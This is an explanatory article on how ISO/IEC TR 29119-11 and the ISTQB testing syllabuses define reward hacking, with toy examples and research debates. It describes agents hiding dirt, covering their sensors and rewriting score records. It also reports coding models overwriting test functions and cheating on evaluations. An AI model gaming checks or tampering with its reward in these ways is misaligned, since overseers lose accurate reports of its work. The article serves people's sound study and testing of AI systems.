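# Reward hacking as defined in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11

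## The definition and the ideas it rests on

Reward hacking is a failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores well on the measure its makers train or judge it by, but does worse at the task the measure stood for. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things out and receiving a numerical score. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), gives software testers their own definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it as a technical report, which offers guidance and sets no binding rules.

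Clause 3.1.65 of the guide defines reward hacking as "activity performed by an agent to maximise its reward function to the detriment of ...". The entry has no notes or example. The guide's alphabetical list of terms has no entries for "agent", "reward function", "objective" or "policy", so readers must get most of the ideas behind the definition from elsewhere, though the entries for "software agent" and "reinforcement learning" help.

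### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. ISO/IEC's entry for "software agent" (3.1.73) similarly describes a digital entity that senses its surroundings and acts to maximize its chance of "successfully achieving its goals". An action is anything the agent can do at a given moment, such as turning left, closing a gripper or producing the next word of an answer. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be as simple as "if there is dirt ahead, drive forward", or it can be a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. It can also involve chance, so that the same situation leads to one action seven times out of ten and another the other three.

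The phrase "its goals" in that entry needs care because the only goal a reinforcement learning algorithm uses is the reward, a number the agent receives after acting. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into that number. Someone has to write the rule, or train a model to supply the number, and usually has a purpose that the rule captures only in part.

The entry for reinforcement learning (3.1.64) describes the task of building a model "using a process of trial and reward to achieve an objective". According to its three notes, the training process calculates a reward each time the model makes a prediction, then runs further trials to improve the reward. The system designer can define the objective, or "definition of success". The reward can be a calculated number that represents how close the system came to the objective in a given trial. The word "can" in that last note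 is important because the designer hopes the reward will track closeness to the objective, but nothing in the method guarantees it. The next entry, reward hacking, concerns the case where the reward does not match how close the system came to the objective.

An agent usually acts many times in a run, and an early action can open up later rewards or close them off. Training therefore aims at a total. In the notation of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, with the sum written out, it is:

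J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

π (pi) is the policy. The reward after the first action is r₀, the reward after the second is r₁, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over many runs, which differ because the surroundings, and perhaps the policy too, involve chance. J(π) is the resulting number, and training ranks policies by it. Strictly, the return is the total from one run and J(π) is the expected return, but "return" here means the average.

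*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains the effect of the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so an agent rewarded for reaching an object has no reason to start moving towards it. With γ below 1, the discounted total stays finite even if the run never ends. For example, a constant reward of R at every step adds up to R/(1 − γ), which is 10 when R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

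### A robot that cleans a room

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates reward hacking with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it might cover them with something it can't see through, or close its eyes.

Suppose a room holds 10 units of dirt. The robot has a camera and earns 1 point for each unit of dirt that vanishes from the camera's view. The objective is the amount of dirt removed from the room. Runs are short, so γ can be 1 and the return is the number of points. Four policies are available.

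| Policy | What the robot does | Reward | Dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | stays where it is | 0 | 0 |
| clean | picks up dirt and bins it | 8 | 8 |
| cover | pushes all the dirt under the rug | 10 | 0 |
| careless | cleans faster, and breaks a vase | 9 | 9 |

Amodei and colleagues explain that an agent can only confirm the state of the world through imperfect perceptions, which often forces designers to reward a partial measure. The cleaning robot is rewarded for what its camera shows because no instrument in the room measures the dirt directly, and the camera comes closest. Under ordinary cleaning the camera is accurate. The "clean" policy scores 8 and removes 8 units of dirt, and "careless" scores 9 and removes 9. A designer who had watched only those two policies would have no reason to suspect the reward function.

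It is also hard to write a different rule with no loophole. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives two examples. A robot rewarded for cleaning messes could earn more reward by making messes to clean, and a delivery robot whose aim is to have no undelivered mail could put all of the mail in the garbage.

### Why training favours "cover"

Reinforcement learning increases the return by repeating a loop. The agent tries something, the reward function scores it, and the training program makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Some of the agent's attempts have to be close to random at first, since it has no other way to find out which behaviour scores well.

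In a toy version of the loop, the robot starts by choosing each of the four policies with equal probability. After each round, the training program multiplies each policy's probability by the reward that policy earns, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Real algorithms make small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network, using noisy samples, but they also push the robot toward policies that earn more reward.

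| Rounds of training | Chance of "cover" | Average reward | Average dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.75 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 9.07 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 52% | 9.35 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 69% | 9.61 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 88% | 9.87 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 96% | 9.96 | 0.38 |

In the first round, "idle" earns nothing and drops out, so the average reward and the amount of dirt removed both go up. After that, the reward keeps rising while the amount of dirt removed falls. "Cover" earns one point more than "careless" and two more than "clean", and these small margins compound until the robot hardly ever does anything but cover. Skalse and colleagues draw a curve of the same shape, in which real performance improves along with the reward for a while, then collapses as the reward keeps climbing. They also point to published experiments that produced similar curves.

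The training program never reads the last column of the table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a policy optimises the reward as implemented, whatever the designer intended, and advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. To owners who logged only the reward, the robot would look nearly perfect at round 30.

Discounting can widen the gap in return between "cover" and "clean", because hiding dirt is quicker than removing it. Suppose the robot needs one step to pick up each unit of dirt but can sweep all ten under the rug in a single step. With γ = 0.9, the eight points for "clean" shrink to about 5.7, while "cover" still gets 10, so the gap grows from 2 points to more than 4.

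*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows trained agents hacking a reward. In one of its grid worlds, an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. When the agent stands on a certain cell, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered. The researchers trained two algorithms that were standard at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each of 20 random starts, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to alter what they observed instead of watering the tomatoes, so they got a high reward but a poor hidden score.

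The researchers put the bucket there on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often loophole-free rewards occur in practice. It shows that an agent trained in the ordinary way will exploit a loophole that is within reach and yields the most reward. Leike and colleagues give a reason not to expect the problem to correct itself, which is that a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. An agent that copes badly with changed surroundings, by contrast, loses reward and so has an incentive to improve.

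An agent cannot tell from its reward alone whether it is doing the task or exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent in the tomato garden could know that the bucket only changes its view, and doesn't water every plant at once as a sprinkler might, when both would produce the same jump in reward. Amodei and colleagues similarly argue that, to an agent, a software bug in its reward function is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy.

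In *Reward Hacking*, a university lecture for beginners, Hasegawa-Johnson says the chief advantage of reinforcement learning is that it can discover strategies its teachers didn't know. The lecture's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Most observers thought one of its moves in the second game was a mistake, but later analysis suggested that the move had greatly raised its chance of winning by a very small margin. A narrow win still counts as a win in Go, where the reward and the objective are very nearly the same. They differ for the cleaning robot, so the same kind of search would lead it to hide dirt under the rug.

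The same ideas apply to language models, many of which now learn by writing answers to problems that a program, called a verifier, accepts or rejects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, sorts the answers into correct ones, rejected ones and "hacks", which the verifier accepts although they are not correct. The expected reward depends only on the total share of answers accepted. A model that is correct 60% of the time and hacks 10% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70 per answer. A model that is correct 30% of the time and hacks 50% of the time gets 0.80, so training favors the second model.

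*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also explains the turning point in the robot's table. As the verifier accepts more answers overall, some of the additional ones are correct, which is a gain. As hacks make up more of the accepted answers, correct answers become less common, which is a loss. Training produces reward hacking once the loss outweighs the gain, which happens after the first round for the robot. Both quantities depend on the policy, which changes during training, so the same run can be harmless at one time and harmful at another.

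### The four conditions

With these ideas in place, the wording of clause 3.1.65 comes apart into four conditions:

1. An agent does something. If the camera fails and reports an empty floor, the reward goes up, but through no activity of the robot's.
2. A reward function scores what the agent does.
3. The activity gains the agent reward.
4. The original objective suffers for it.

Later sections examine each of these conditions in turn.

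The third is a slightly loose reading, since it requires only a gain in reward, while the guide says "maximise", which strictly means getting the highest reward possible. Hardly any trained agent could meet that standard, and Skalse and colleagues note that the known examples of reward hacking are not all optimal by the reward in question. A robot that put nine units of dirt under the rug and missed the tenth would still be hacking its reward.

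"Cover" meets all four conditions because the robot acts, the points rule scores the action, it earns 10 where "clean" earns 8, and all the dirt is still in the room. "Idle" doesn't meet them because it gains nothing, and "clean" doesn't because it gains reward by doing the job. "Careless" is harder to classify. It earns more than "clean" and removes more dirt, so it does no harm to the objective as stated, but it breaks the owners' vase. Whether clause 3.1.65 covers their complaint depends on whether the original objective included keeping the vase intact, which nobody had written down.

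## Where the definition came from and how testers are taught it

The definition in clause 3.1.65 comes from work on software testing standards rather than from AI research. Subcommittee SC 7, which covers software and systems engineering, prepared the guide, and ISO/IEC's working group on software testing drafted it. SC 7 is part of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. JTC 1 has also had a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, since 2017, but SC 42 did not prepare the guide.

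### Reward hacking in the ISO/IEC guide

The guide is mainly for testers who are new to AI. As a technical report, it can include material that doesn't normally go into an International Standard, such as a description of the "state of the art". It sets no binding rules, so a tester who catches an agent hacking its reward can't report a breach of TR 29119-11. The tester has to report that the system fails its own requirements, which is easier if those requirements are written down.

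According to ISO/IEC, the main challenge in testing AI-based systems is the test oracle problem. A test oracle is the source of information a tester uses to decide whether a test has passed. It is often a specification, but many AI systems have only a poor one. The reward would be a bad oracle for the cleaning robot, even though the training program already produces it, because pushing all the dirt under the rug earns the top score. Passing that robot would be a false positive, which the guide defines as the "incorrect reporting of a pass when in reality it is a failure". Its example is a referee who awards a goal that was offside.

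Reward hacking has its own heading, 5.4, in the clause on the characteristics of AI systems. It comes after 5.2, on aligning systems with human values, and 5.3, on side effects, which are harms to things the stated goal left out. Both 5.4 and 5.5 begin on page 24, so the discussion of reward hacking takes up less than a page. The public preview of the guide includes the definition but ends at page 9, so it leaves out 5.4.

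Clause 6.1, on the challenges of testing, has a heading for each of the seven characteristics in 5.1, including autonomy, bias and complexity. Neither 6.1 nor the later clauses on test methods have a heading for reward hacking or side effects.

### The research behind the definition

The drafters cited other standards for the definitions of "neural network" and "safety" but cited no source for reward hacking, so the wording is probably their own. The idea very likely comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that sets out five research problems: avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking, supervising systems when human feedback is limited, exploring safely, and coping with conditions that differ from those in training. The guide covers side effects and reward hacking in the same order, and defines the fifth problem under its technical name, distributional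 shift.

Amodei and colleagues describe a reward function as a designer's attempt to turn an informal intention into a formal rule. Reward hacking happens when a solution literally satisfies the rule but defeats the intention. They list six ways this can happen.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its example of an agent that can only partly observe its goal. The paper notes that, in theory, there is always some reward function, based only on what the agent sees and does, that would lead to the same behaviour as the true goal. In practice, that function would often be too hard to use because it would have to track long and complicated chains of events.

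Complicated systems are another cause of reward hacking. Just as longer and more intricate programs have more bugs, an agent with more strategies open to it is more likely to find one that breaks the reward function. Rewards for abstract qualities can also be hacked. Nobody can write a formula for whether an essay is helpful, for instance, so developers train a model to judge it, and that model can give very high scores to work that doesn't deserve them.

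Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper's example, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain, so the amount it uses is no longer a good measure of how much it cleans.

Feedback loops are a special case of Goodhart's law. Suppose a website shows popular advertisements in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, which count as popularity and make the type larger still. An advertisement with a brief lucky start can come to dominate the page, and its clicks no longer indicate whether people find it useful.

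Amodei and colleagues call the remaining cause "environmental embedding". A physical device, such as a sensor or a chip, has to compute the reward, and a capable enough agent could interfere with that device. A board-game program, for example, might tamper with the sensor that counts the score. They consider this especially hard to prevent, and especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent could gain by coercing that person.

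"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that developers of fairly simple systems could often correct reward hacking without much harm. For example, a broken feedback loop in an advertising system would show up in testing or cost some revenue until someone replaced the system. The paper predicted more serious trouble from agents with complicated rewards and longer tasks.

Amodei and colleagues contrast the formal rule with the designer's intent, so a solution that defeats the intent is a hack whether or not anyone can measure the harm. The guide's definition, in clause 3.1.65, refers instead to an "original objective" and requires a "detriment" to it. This suits testers, who need something to compare a result with, but they still have to work out what the objective was and how much worse the result has to be.

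### The 2021 syllabus

Testers can also learn the term by studying for a certificate. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) publishes syllabuses that training companies use to design courses and certification bodies use to write exam questions. Its *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021) covered side effects and reward hacking together in section 2.6. Candidates had to be able to explain how both occur.

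The section cites Amodei and colleagues and uses their phrases. According to the section, reward hacking can result when a system achieves a specified goal by a "clever" or "easy" solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In its example, an AI system teaching itself to play an arcade game has the goal of achieving the highest score. The system alters the data record that stores the highest score instead of playing well.

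If the reward function reads that record, the example meets all four conditions of the definition: the system acts, a reward function scores its actions, the score rises, and the system doesn't get better at the game. But it is an extreme case, like the board-game program that tampers with its sensor. The cleaning robot hacks its reward without tampering with its camera or its points rule. A student who remembers only the arcade game might look for tampering and miss a system that exploits an ordinary loophole.

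The syllabus also has a glossary, with a definition adapted from the ISO/IEC guide. The four wordings differ in who acts, what the actor gains and what suffers:

| Source | Who acts | What the actor gains | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | an agent | a high value on a formal objective | the designer's intent |
| ISO/IEC, clause 3.1.65 | an agent | reward | the original objective |
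| Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, section 2.6 | an AI-based system | a specified goal | the designer's intent |
| Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, glossary | an intelligent agent | reward | the original objective |

Section 2.6 is broader than the glossary in the same syllabus, because a system can have a specified goal without having a reward function. For example, a route planner can be programmed to find the shortest path without being trained with rewards.

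The glossary defines an "intelligent agent" as an autonomous program that directs its activity towards goals, which is close to the guide's entry for "software agent". The glossary also defines a reward function, which the guide's list of terms does not, as "a function that defines the success of reinforcement learning". That definition is awkward because it implies that the arcade system succeeded. The system failed only by some other standard, which is why the definition of reward hacking needs the words "original objective".

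Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also advised testers that independent tests can reveal reward hacking if they measure success differently from the agent. For the cleaning robot, that could mean weighing the dirt in the bin instead of checking the camera. Self-learning systems continue to change as they operate, so one that passes its tests before release could start hacking its reward later. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warned that these systems need limits on how they change, and referred readers to section 2.6 for examples of what can go wrong.

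### An exam question on reward hacking

In question 7 of the American Software Testing Qualifications Board (ASTQB) sample exam for the 2021 syllabus, an AI system is supposed to guess a word in five tries or fewer. The word changes each time, yet the system keeps getting it in one try. A closer look shows that it doesn't record its guesses until it gets one right. Candidates must decide whether this is a side effect, transparency, bias or reward hacking.

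The answer is reward hacking, because the system has found a way to reach the goal without any penalty for wrong guesses. There is no side effect, because nothing outside the task is harmed, and no bias, because no group of people is treated worse. Transparency is also wrong, because in the syllabus it means how easily someone can find out which algorithm and training data produced the model. It is the most tempting wrong answer because the system's record hides what it did.

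The question is harder if a candidate applies the definition strictly. The question doesn't give a scoring rule, so suppose the system earns 10 points for finding the word and loses 1 for each wrong guess on record.

| Guesses really made | Reward with a full record | Reward with wrong guesses left out | Within five tries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | yes |
| 9 | 2 | 10 | no |

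If there are any wrong guesses, leaving them out raises the reward. It also gives every version of the system the same 10 points, so training no longer favours versions that guess better.

Whether the objective suffers depends on how many guesses the system really makes, which the question omits. A system that makes nine misses the five-try limit and hides the failure. A system that makes three would have met the limit anyway, so its owners get the result they asked for, but the missing entries leave them without an accurate record.

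It is also unclear whether the system is responsible for the gap in the record. If it learned to hold back its guesses, then holding them back is an activity performed by an agent. If a programmer wrote logging code that saves only correct guesses, the system has done nothing unusual, and the fault is like a broken camera that shows a clean floor. Reward hacking is still the best of the four answers. A tester who found the same evidence at work would need to count the actual guesses and find out which part of the program controls what is recorded before reporting it.

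### The 2026 syllabus

Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026) rewrote the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* as version 2.0, which ISTQB released on 17 April 2026. The new version keeps the 2021 wording of the reward hacking definition in its list of AI terms, but omits Section 2.6, including its learning objective and the arcade game.

The new chapter 2 follows ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard that sets out quality characteristics for AI systems, such as robustness, transparency and an operator's ability to intervene. Those characteristics don't include reward hacking. The chapter's teaching time fell from 105 minutes to 45, and the table of acceptance criteria no longer includes the advice about independent tests. The release notes mention consolidated quality characteristics and a shorter course, with a minimum of three days instead of four, but not reward hacking.

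The term appears once in the chapters on testing (4 to 7), in a table of risks to machine learning models. The risk is "Model exhibits reward hacking" and the remedy is "Reward hacking testing". The rows for overfitting and drift refer readers to sections that explain the tests, but the rows for reward hacking and side effects do not.

Candidates must memorise the definitions of the keywords listed at the start of each chapter. Reward hacking was a keyword of chapter 2 in 2021 but isn't a keyword of any chapter in 2026, so candidates no longer have to memorise its definition. An examiner could still ask which kind of testing addresses reward hacking, though the answer would mostly repeat the wording of the question.

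Reward hacking is at least as relevant to the course as before, since version 2.0 adds material on large language models, many of which now learn from rewards. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list the design of the reward function among the challenges of reinforcement learning, but they no longer explain what happens when that design goes wrong.

Both versions of the syllabus are in use for now. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI)*, exams and courses based on the 2021 syllabus will end after 21 April 2027 in English and after 21 October 2027 in other languages. Until then, newly certified testers may have learned quite different amounts about reward hacking, depending on which version they studied.

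### The guide's present standing

ISO and IEC began a periodic review of the guide on 15 October 2025. After such a review, a committee can confirm, revise or withdraw the document. ISO/IEC's catalogue now lists the review as closed and the guide as still published, but doesn't give the outcome. For now, clause 3.1.65 is unchanged from 2020.

ISO/IEC's newer *Artificial intelligence* (TS 42119-2), published in November 2025, covers much of the same ground. This time the software and AI subcommittees prepared the document together. Unlike the guide, it is a technical specification, so it contains requirements as well as guidance. It bases the choice of tests on an AI system's risks and draws on the general ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 standards for software testing.

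The 2020 guide has a heading for reward hacking, but the specification does not. If the specification covers it, the most likely places are a subclause on "specialist AI model test types" and an annex with an example risk assessment. Other parts of the series cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and how to assess systems that generate text from prompts.

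## What counts as the reward function, and must the agent be seeking it?

Clause 3.1.65 ties reward hacking to what an agent does "to maximise its reward function", but people who build and test AI systems now use "reward" for at least four things. Some are scores that change the agent's behaviour, others are scores that don't, and one may involve no score at all.

### Four things called reward

The simplest kind of reward function is a formula that a designer writes by hand, such as the cleaning robot's points rule. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds and should bring only the diamonds to a goal area. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks, so three diamonds and one rock earn 2. A program calculates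 this number as the agent moves, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the policy.

For qualities that no formula captures, such as politeness, developers collect people's judgements of sample answers and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model then scores answers from the model being trained, and training adjusts that model based on the scores. If the reward model mistakenly scores some kinds of answers too highly, training favours those answers too. *confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a reward model that favours a particular word, such as "genuinely", more than its developers intended.

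For computer code, the reward often comes from an automatic grader such as a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and check its output. In the experiment behind *Steering RL Training*, the small language model Qwen3-4B receives reward for solving programming problems. During training, the training program uses the grader's results to update the model. Developers can run the same test suite on a finished model, but then they report the results without changing the model.

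The fourth kind is a score that the instructions only mention. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, the model gets a multiple-choice question and a statement that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. In another, it works in customer service and must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The customers are also language models, one friendly and one belligerent. The researchers measure how much more often the model withholds the link from the belligerent one, so the test works even if no customer ever submits a rating.

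| Kind of reward | What computes it | When | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | a program that applies the designer's rule | as the agent acts in training | yes |
| Reward model | a second model, trained on people's judgements | after each answer in training | yes |
| Test suite | a program that runs the agent's code | in training, in evaluation, or in both | only in training |
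| Score named in the instructions | possibly nothing | after the agent has acted, if ever | no |

ISO/IEC's entry for reinforcement learning describes the reward as a number that the training process calculates. By that description, the formula and the reward model are reward functions. A test suite is one while it is being used to train a model, but a score that exists only in the instructions is not. Common usage is looser. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people reserve "reward hacking" for exploits during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation function, even after training. They call the behaviour "specification gaming" and count any action that developers or users didn't intend and that an evaluation function scores highly.

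### Loopholes and tampering

An agent can exploit a reward function as it stands, or it can interfere with the machinery that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues call that machinery the reward process. It includes the implemented reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, and whatever collects the information the function needs. It may also include a way for the user to update the function. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on any part of this process. Everitt and colleagues exclude "gaming" from the term, because a gaming agent leaves the process alone and finds behaviour that scores well under it.

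They divide tampering into two types. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the function's code or output, or the feedback that trains it. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. In input tampering, the function stays the same but the agent corrupts the information that reaches it. The bucket in the tomato garden is an example, since it makes every plant look watered.

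The vocabulary varies between sources. CeSIA's *Specification Gaming*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, makes the same division but adds "wireheading", in which the agent overwrites the reward value in the computer's memory. Everitt and colleagues also use that word for changes to the reward function's code.

Whoever sets up a reward function assumes that certain conditions will hold, such as that the agent won't edit the code or interfere with the feedback. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with its reward function when it makes one of those conditions fail. The same idea applies to inputs. If the cleaning robot covered its camera, it would be tampering, because the setup assumes that the camera can see the room. Pushing dirt under the rug is a less clear case. It is most naturally called a loophole, since the camera and the points rule both still work as designed.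 But an owner who had assumed that dirt out of view was in the bin could say that the robot had corrupted the camera's evidence. Writing the assumptions down before a test makes such a dispute easier to settle.

In the 2021 testing syllabus's arcade example, a system alters the record of the highest score, which is tampering. Normally, the game's own rule awards the points and updates the record. The system writes to the record directly, so the number no longer depends on play. Everitt and colleagues list a very similar case under reward function tampering. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score. By contrast, a player who finds a spot where the game awards the same points repeatedly has found a loophole, because the game's own rule still awards them.

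The ISO/IEC definition clearly covers loopholes. It also covers input tampering, which raises the reward function's output without changing the function. It is less clear whether it covers function tampering. Suppose the cleaning robot rewrites its points rule to return 1,000 whatever the camera shows. It has earned nothing under the old rule, so it has maximised "its reward function" only if that phrase means whichever rule currently supplies its reward.

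That reading is probably right. Amodei and colleagues, the likely source of the idea, counted interference with the device that computes the reward as one cause of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues likewise describe reward hacking as a problem of unintended reward "for any reason", and treat tampering as a narrower subject. Testers should still report which of the two happened, because the repairs differ. Better access controls would protect a score record but wouldn't stop an agent from hiding dirt under a rug.

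In 2019, Everitt and colleagues thought that agents mostly could not yet tamper seriously. Tampering has since become easy to produce in small experiments. The environment in *Steering RL Training* deliberately lets Qwen3-4B overwrite run_tests(), the function that evaluates its answers, and the model learns to do so in ordinary training without being prompted to cheat. It can do this because its code runs in the same place as the code that evaluates it. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent can tamper when it acts in the environment where its reward is computed.

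### Whether a deployed model can hack its reward

Many recent reports of reward hacking concern finished models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, defines it as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. The researchers behind it then looked for it in three commercial coding agents, and observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Nobody was training those agents on the benchmark's scores. *confusion around the term reward hacking* cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes for the opposite view, that cheating by OpenAI's model o3 is not reward hacking at all. Applied to clause 3.1.65, the case against the wider use goes like this:

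1. The definition requires the agent to act to maximise its own reward function.
2. Reward functions operate only during training.
3. A deployed model is not being trained.
4. Therefore a deployed model cannot hack its reward.

The wording supports the first premise. The clause refers to "its reward function", and a test suite that an outside evaluator runs once on a finished model is hard to describe as the model's own. The score has no effect on the model, which would behave the same way afterwards if it had scored zero. This strict reading doesn't make the clause useless to testers, even if they mostly see finished systems, because the guide also covers systems that go on learning, and testers can examine a model during its development.

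The second premise is too strong, because some agents need a reward function for as long as they run. They choose actions by calculating which plan will bring the most reward. For example, a warehouse robot that plans its route by maximising deliveries minus collisions still uses that formula while it works. If it finds a plan that scores well but delivers nothing, it is hacking its reward in deployment on any reading of the clause.

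The third premise is true of a frozen language model, but not of every deployed system. Everitt and colleagues study agents that learn while in use, and mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content, then deployed systems are already tampering with their rewards. Language models may also come to learn in use. In the LessWrong discussion of AI researcher Alex Turner's essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one participant calls it an open question whether the first human-level AIs will have a reward signal in deployment, and guesses that they will.

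So the argument fails as a general claim, but it does apply to a frozen language model with no reward function of its own. The usual reply is that habits learned in training persist. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes this reply in a footnote. METR follows common practice in calling any cheating on a task "reward hacking", but notes that the models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It takes the cheating as evidence that the models learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the habit over to presumably similar tasks.

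The reply may well be correct about where the behaviour comes from, but it doesn't supply the missing reward function. If METR is right, the reward hacking happened in training and the tester is seeing its effects. Cheating by a frozen model also doesn't prove that reward hacking happened in training, and *confusion around the term reward hacking* lists other possible causes. A model can learn to cheat from training on documents about reward hacking. Training with a sound reward might also have made the model persistent, which might lead it to cheat when a task is too hard.

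The best evidence on this question comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four models with versions of the same models that had been trained further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the further-trained model gamed specifications more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, and these models' training had included coding problems. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes gaming more common, but it doesn't show that the training rewarded gaming. The researchers leave open the possibility that the models generalised from harmless training.

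A tester can stay within clause 3.1.65 by reporting that a frozen model gamed a named test suite. To call the behaviour reward hacking, the tester would need to know something about how the developers trained the model, such as whether the training environments had the same loophole.

### Two readings of "to maximise"

The words "to maximise" raise a separate difficulty, even when everyone agrees on the reward function. In everyday English, doing something "to maximise" a number means aiming to make that number as large as possible. On this reading, an agent hacks its reward only if it represents the reward in some way and picks actions because it expects them to earn more of it.

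People also use this grammar for things without aims. They say that a thermostat switches on the heating to keep a room at 20 degrees, although the purpose lies in the thermostat's design. On this reading, the clause is satisfied if training strengthened the behaviour because of the reward it earned.

The two readings give different answers for the toy cleaning robot, which consists of four probabilities that training adjusted and has no representation of points. If reward hacking required an agent to seek reward, this robot could never do it, and neither could most of the agents that made the term familiar. A well-known example is a program that learned to steer a boat in circles in the racing game CoastRunners, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, state that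 the boat was not seeking reward in their sense, because the program had no awareness of its situation.

The weaker reading is better, because a definition of reward hacking that left out the boat would be strange. Everitt and colleagues take a similar approach to tampering. In their terms, an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. They add that exploiting such an opportunity may or may not require advanced reasoning.

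The readings also differ over attempts that fail. METR describes a programming task on which models often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming the answers were accessible. METR counted this as reward hacking because the behaviour might have come from hacking in training, but said that it wasn't clearly cheating. The attempt would be reward hacking under a reading based on aims, but not under one based on results, because it gained nothing.

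### Turner's argument and the replies

Whether trained agents aim at reward has been in dispute since 2022, when Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that a system trained to get reward need not end up wanting it, as many people had assumed, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a point after recognising dirt and picking it up, training strengthens those behaviours. A desire for points grows only if thoughts about points were already helping to produce the behaviour.

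Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it collects. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply, reports an objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans, because a program built to search possible futures for the one with the most reward has reward as its target. Gwern's objection limits the scope of Turner's claim, but it has less force for language models, because reinforcement learning on them commonly uses policy-gradient methods.

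When language models began to cheat on coding tasks, some readers concluded that Turner had been wrong. Turner replied in a later essay that the word "reward" had misled them. A model that writes a test's expected answers directly into its code has found an unintended way to do what looks like the task, which is different from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

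Turner later retracted one argument from the 2022 essay, which assumed that agents would know nothing about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models learn about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

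Some participants in the discussion doubted that the distinction mattered much. One suggested that models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with the tests, which is closer to seeking the reward than to doing what people intended. Another asked what anyone would do differently if they learned that a model was a "true" reward optimiser, which would overwrite its reward if it could, rather than a weak one, which only looks for high-scoring behaviour. The reply was that developers would have to work harder to protect the reward function itself.

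A third participant thought it quite plausible that AI systems would care about literal reward, comparing them to people who become addicted to drugs. The analogy shows that a learning system can end up this way, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen. Nobody in the discussion had an experiment that could settle the question.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

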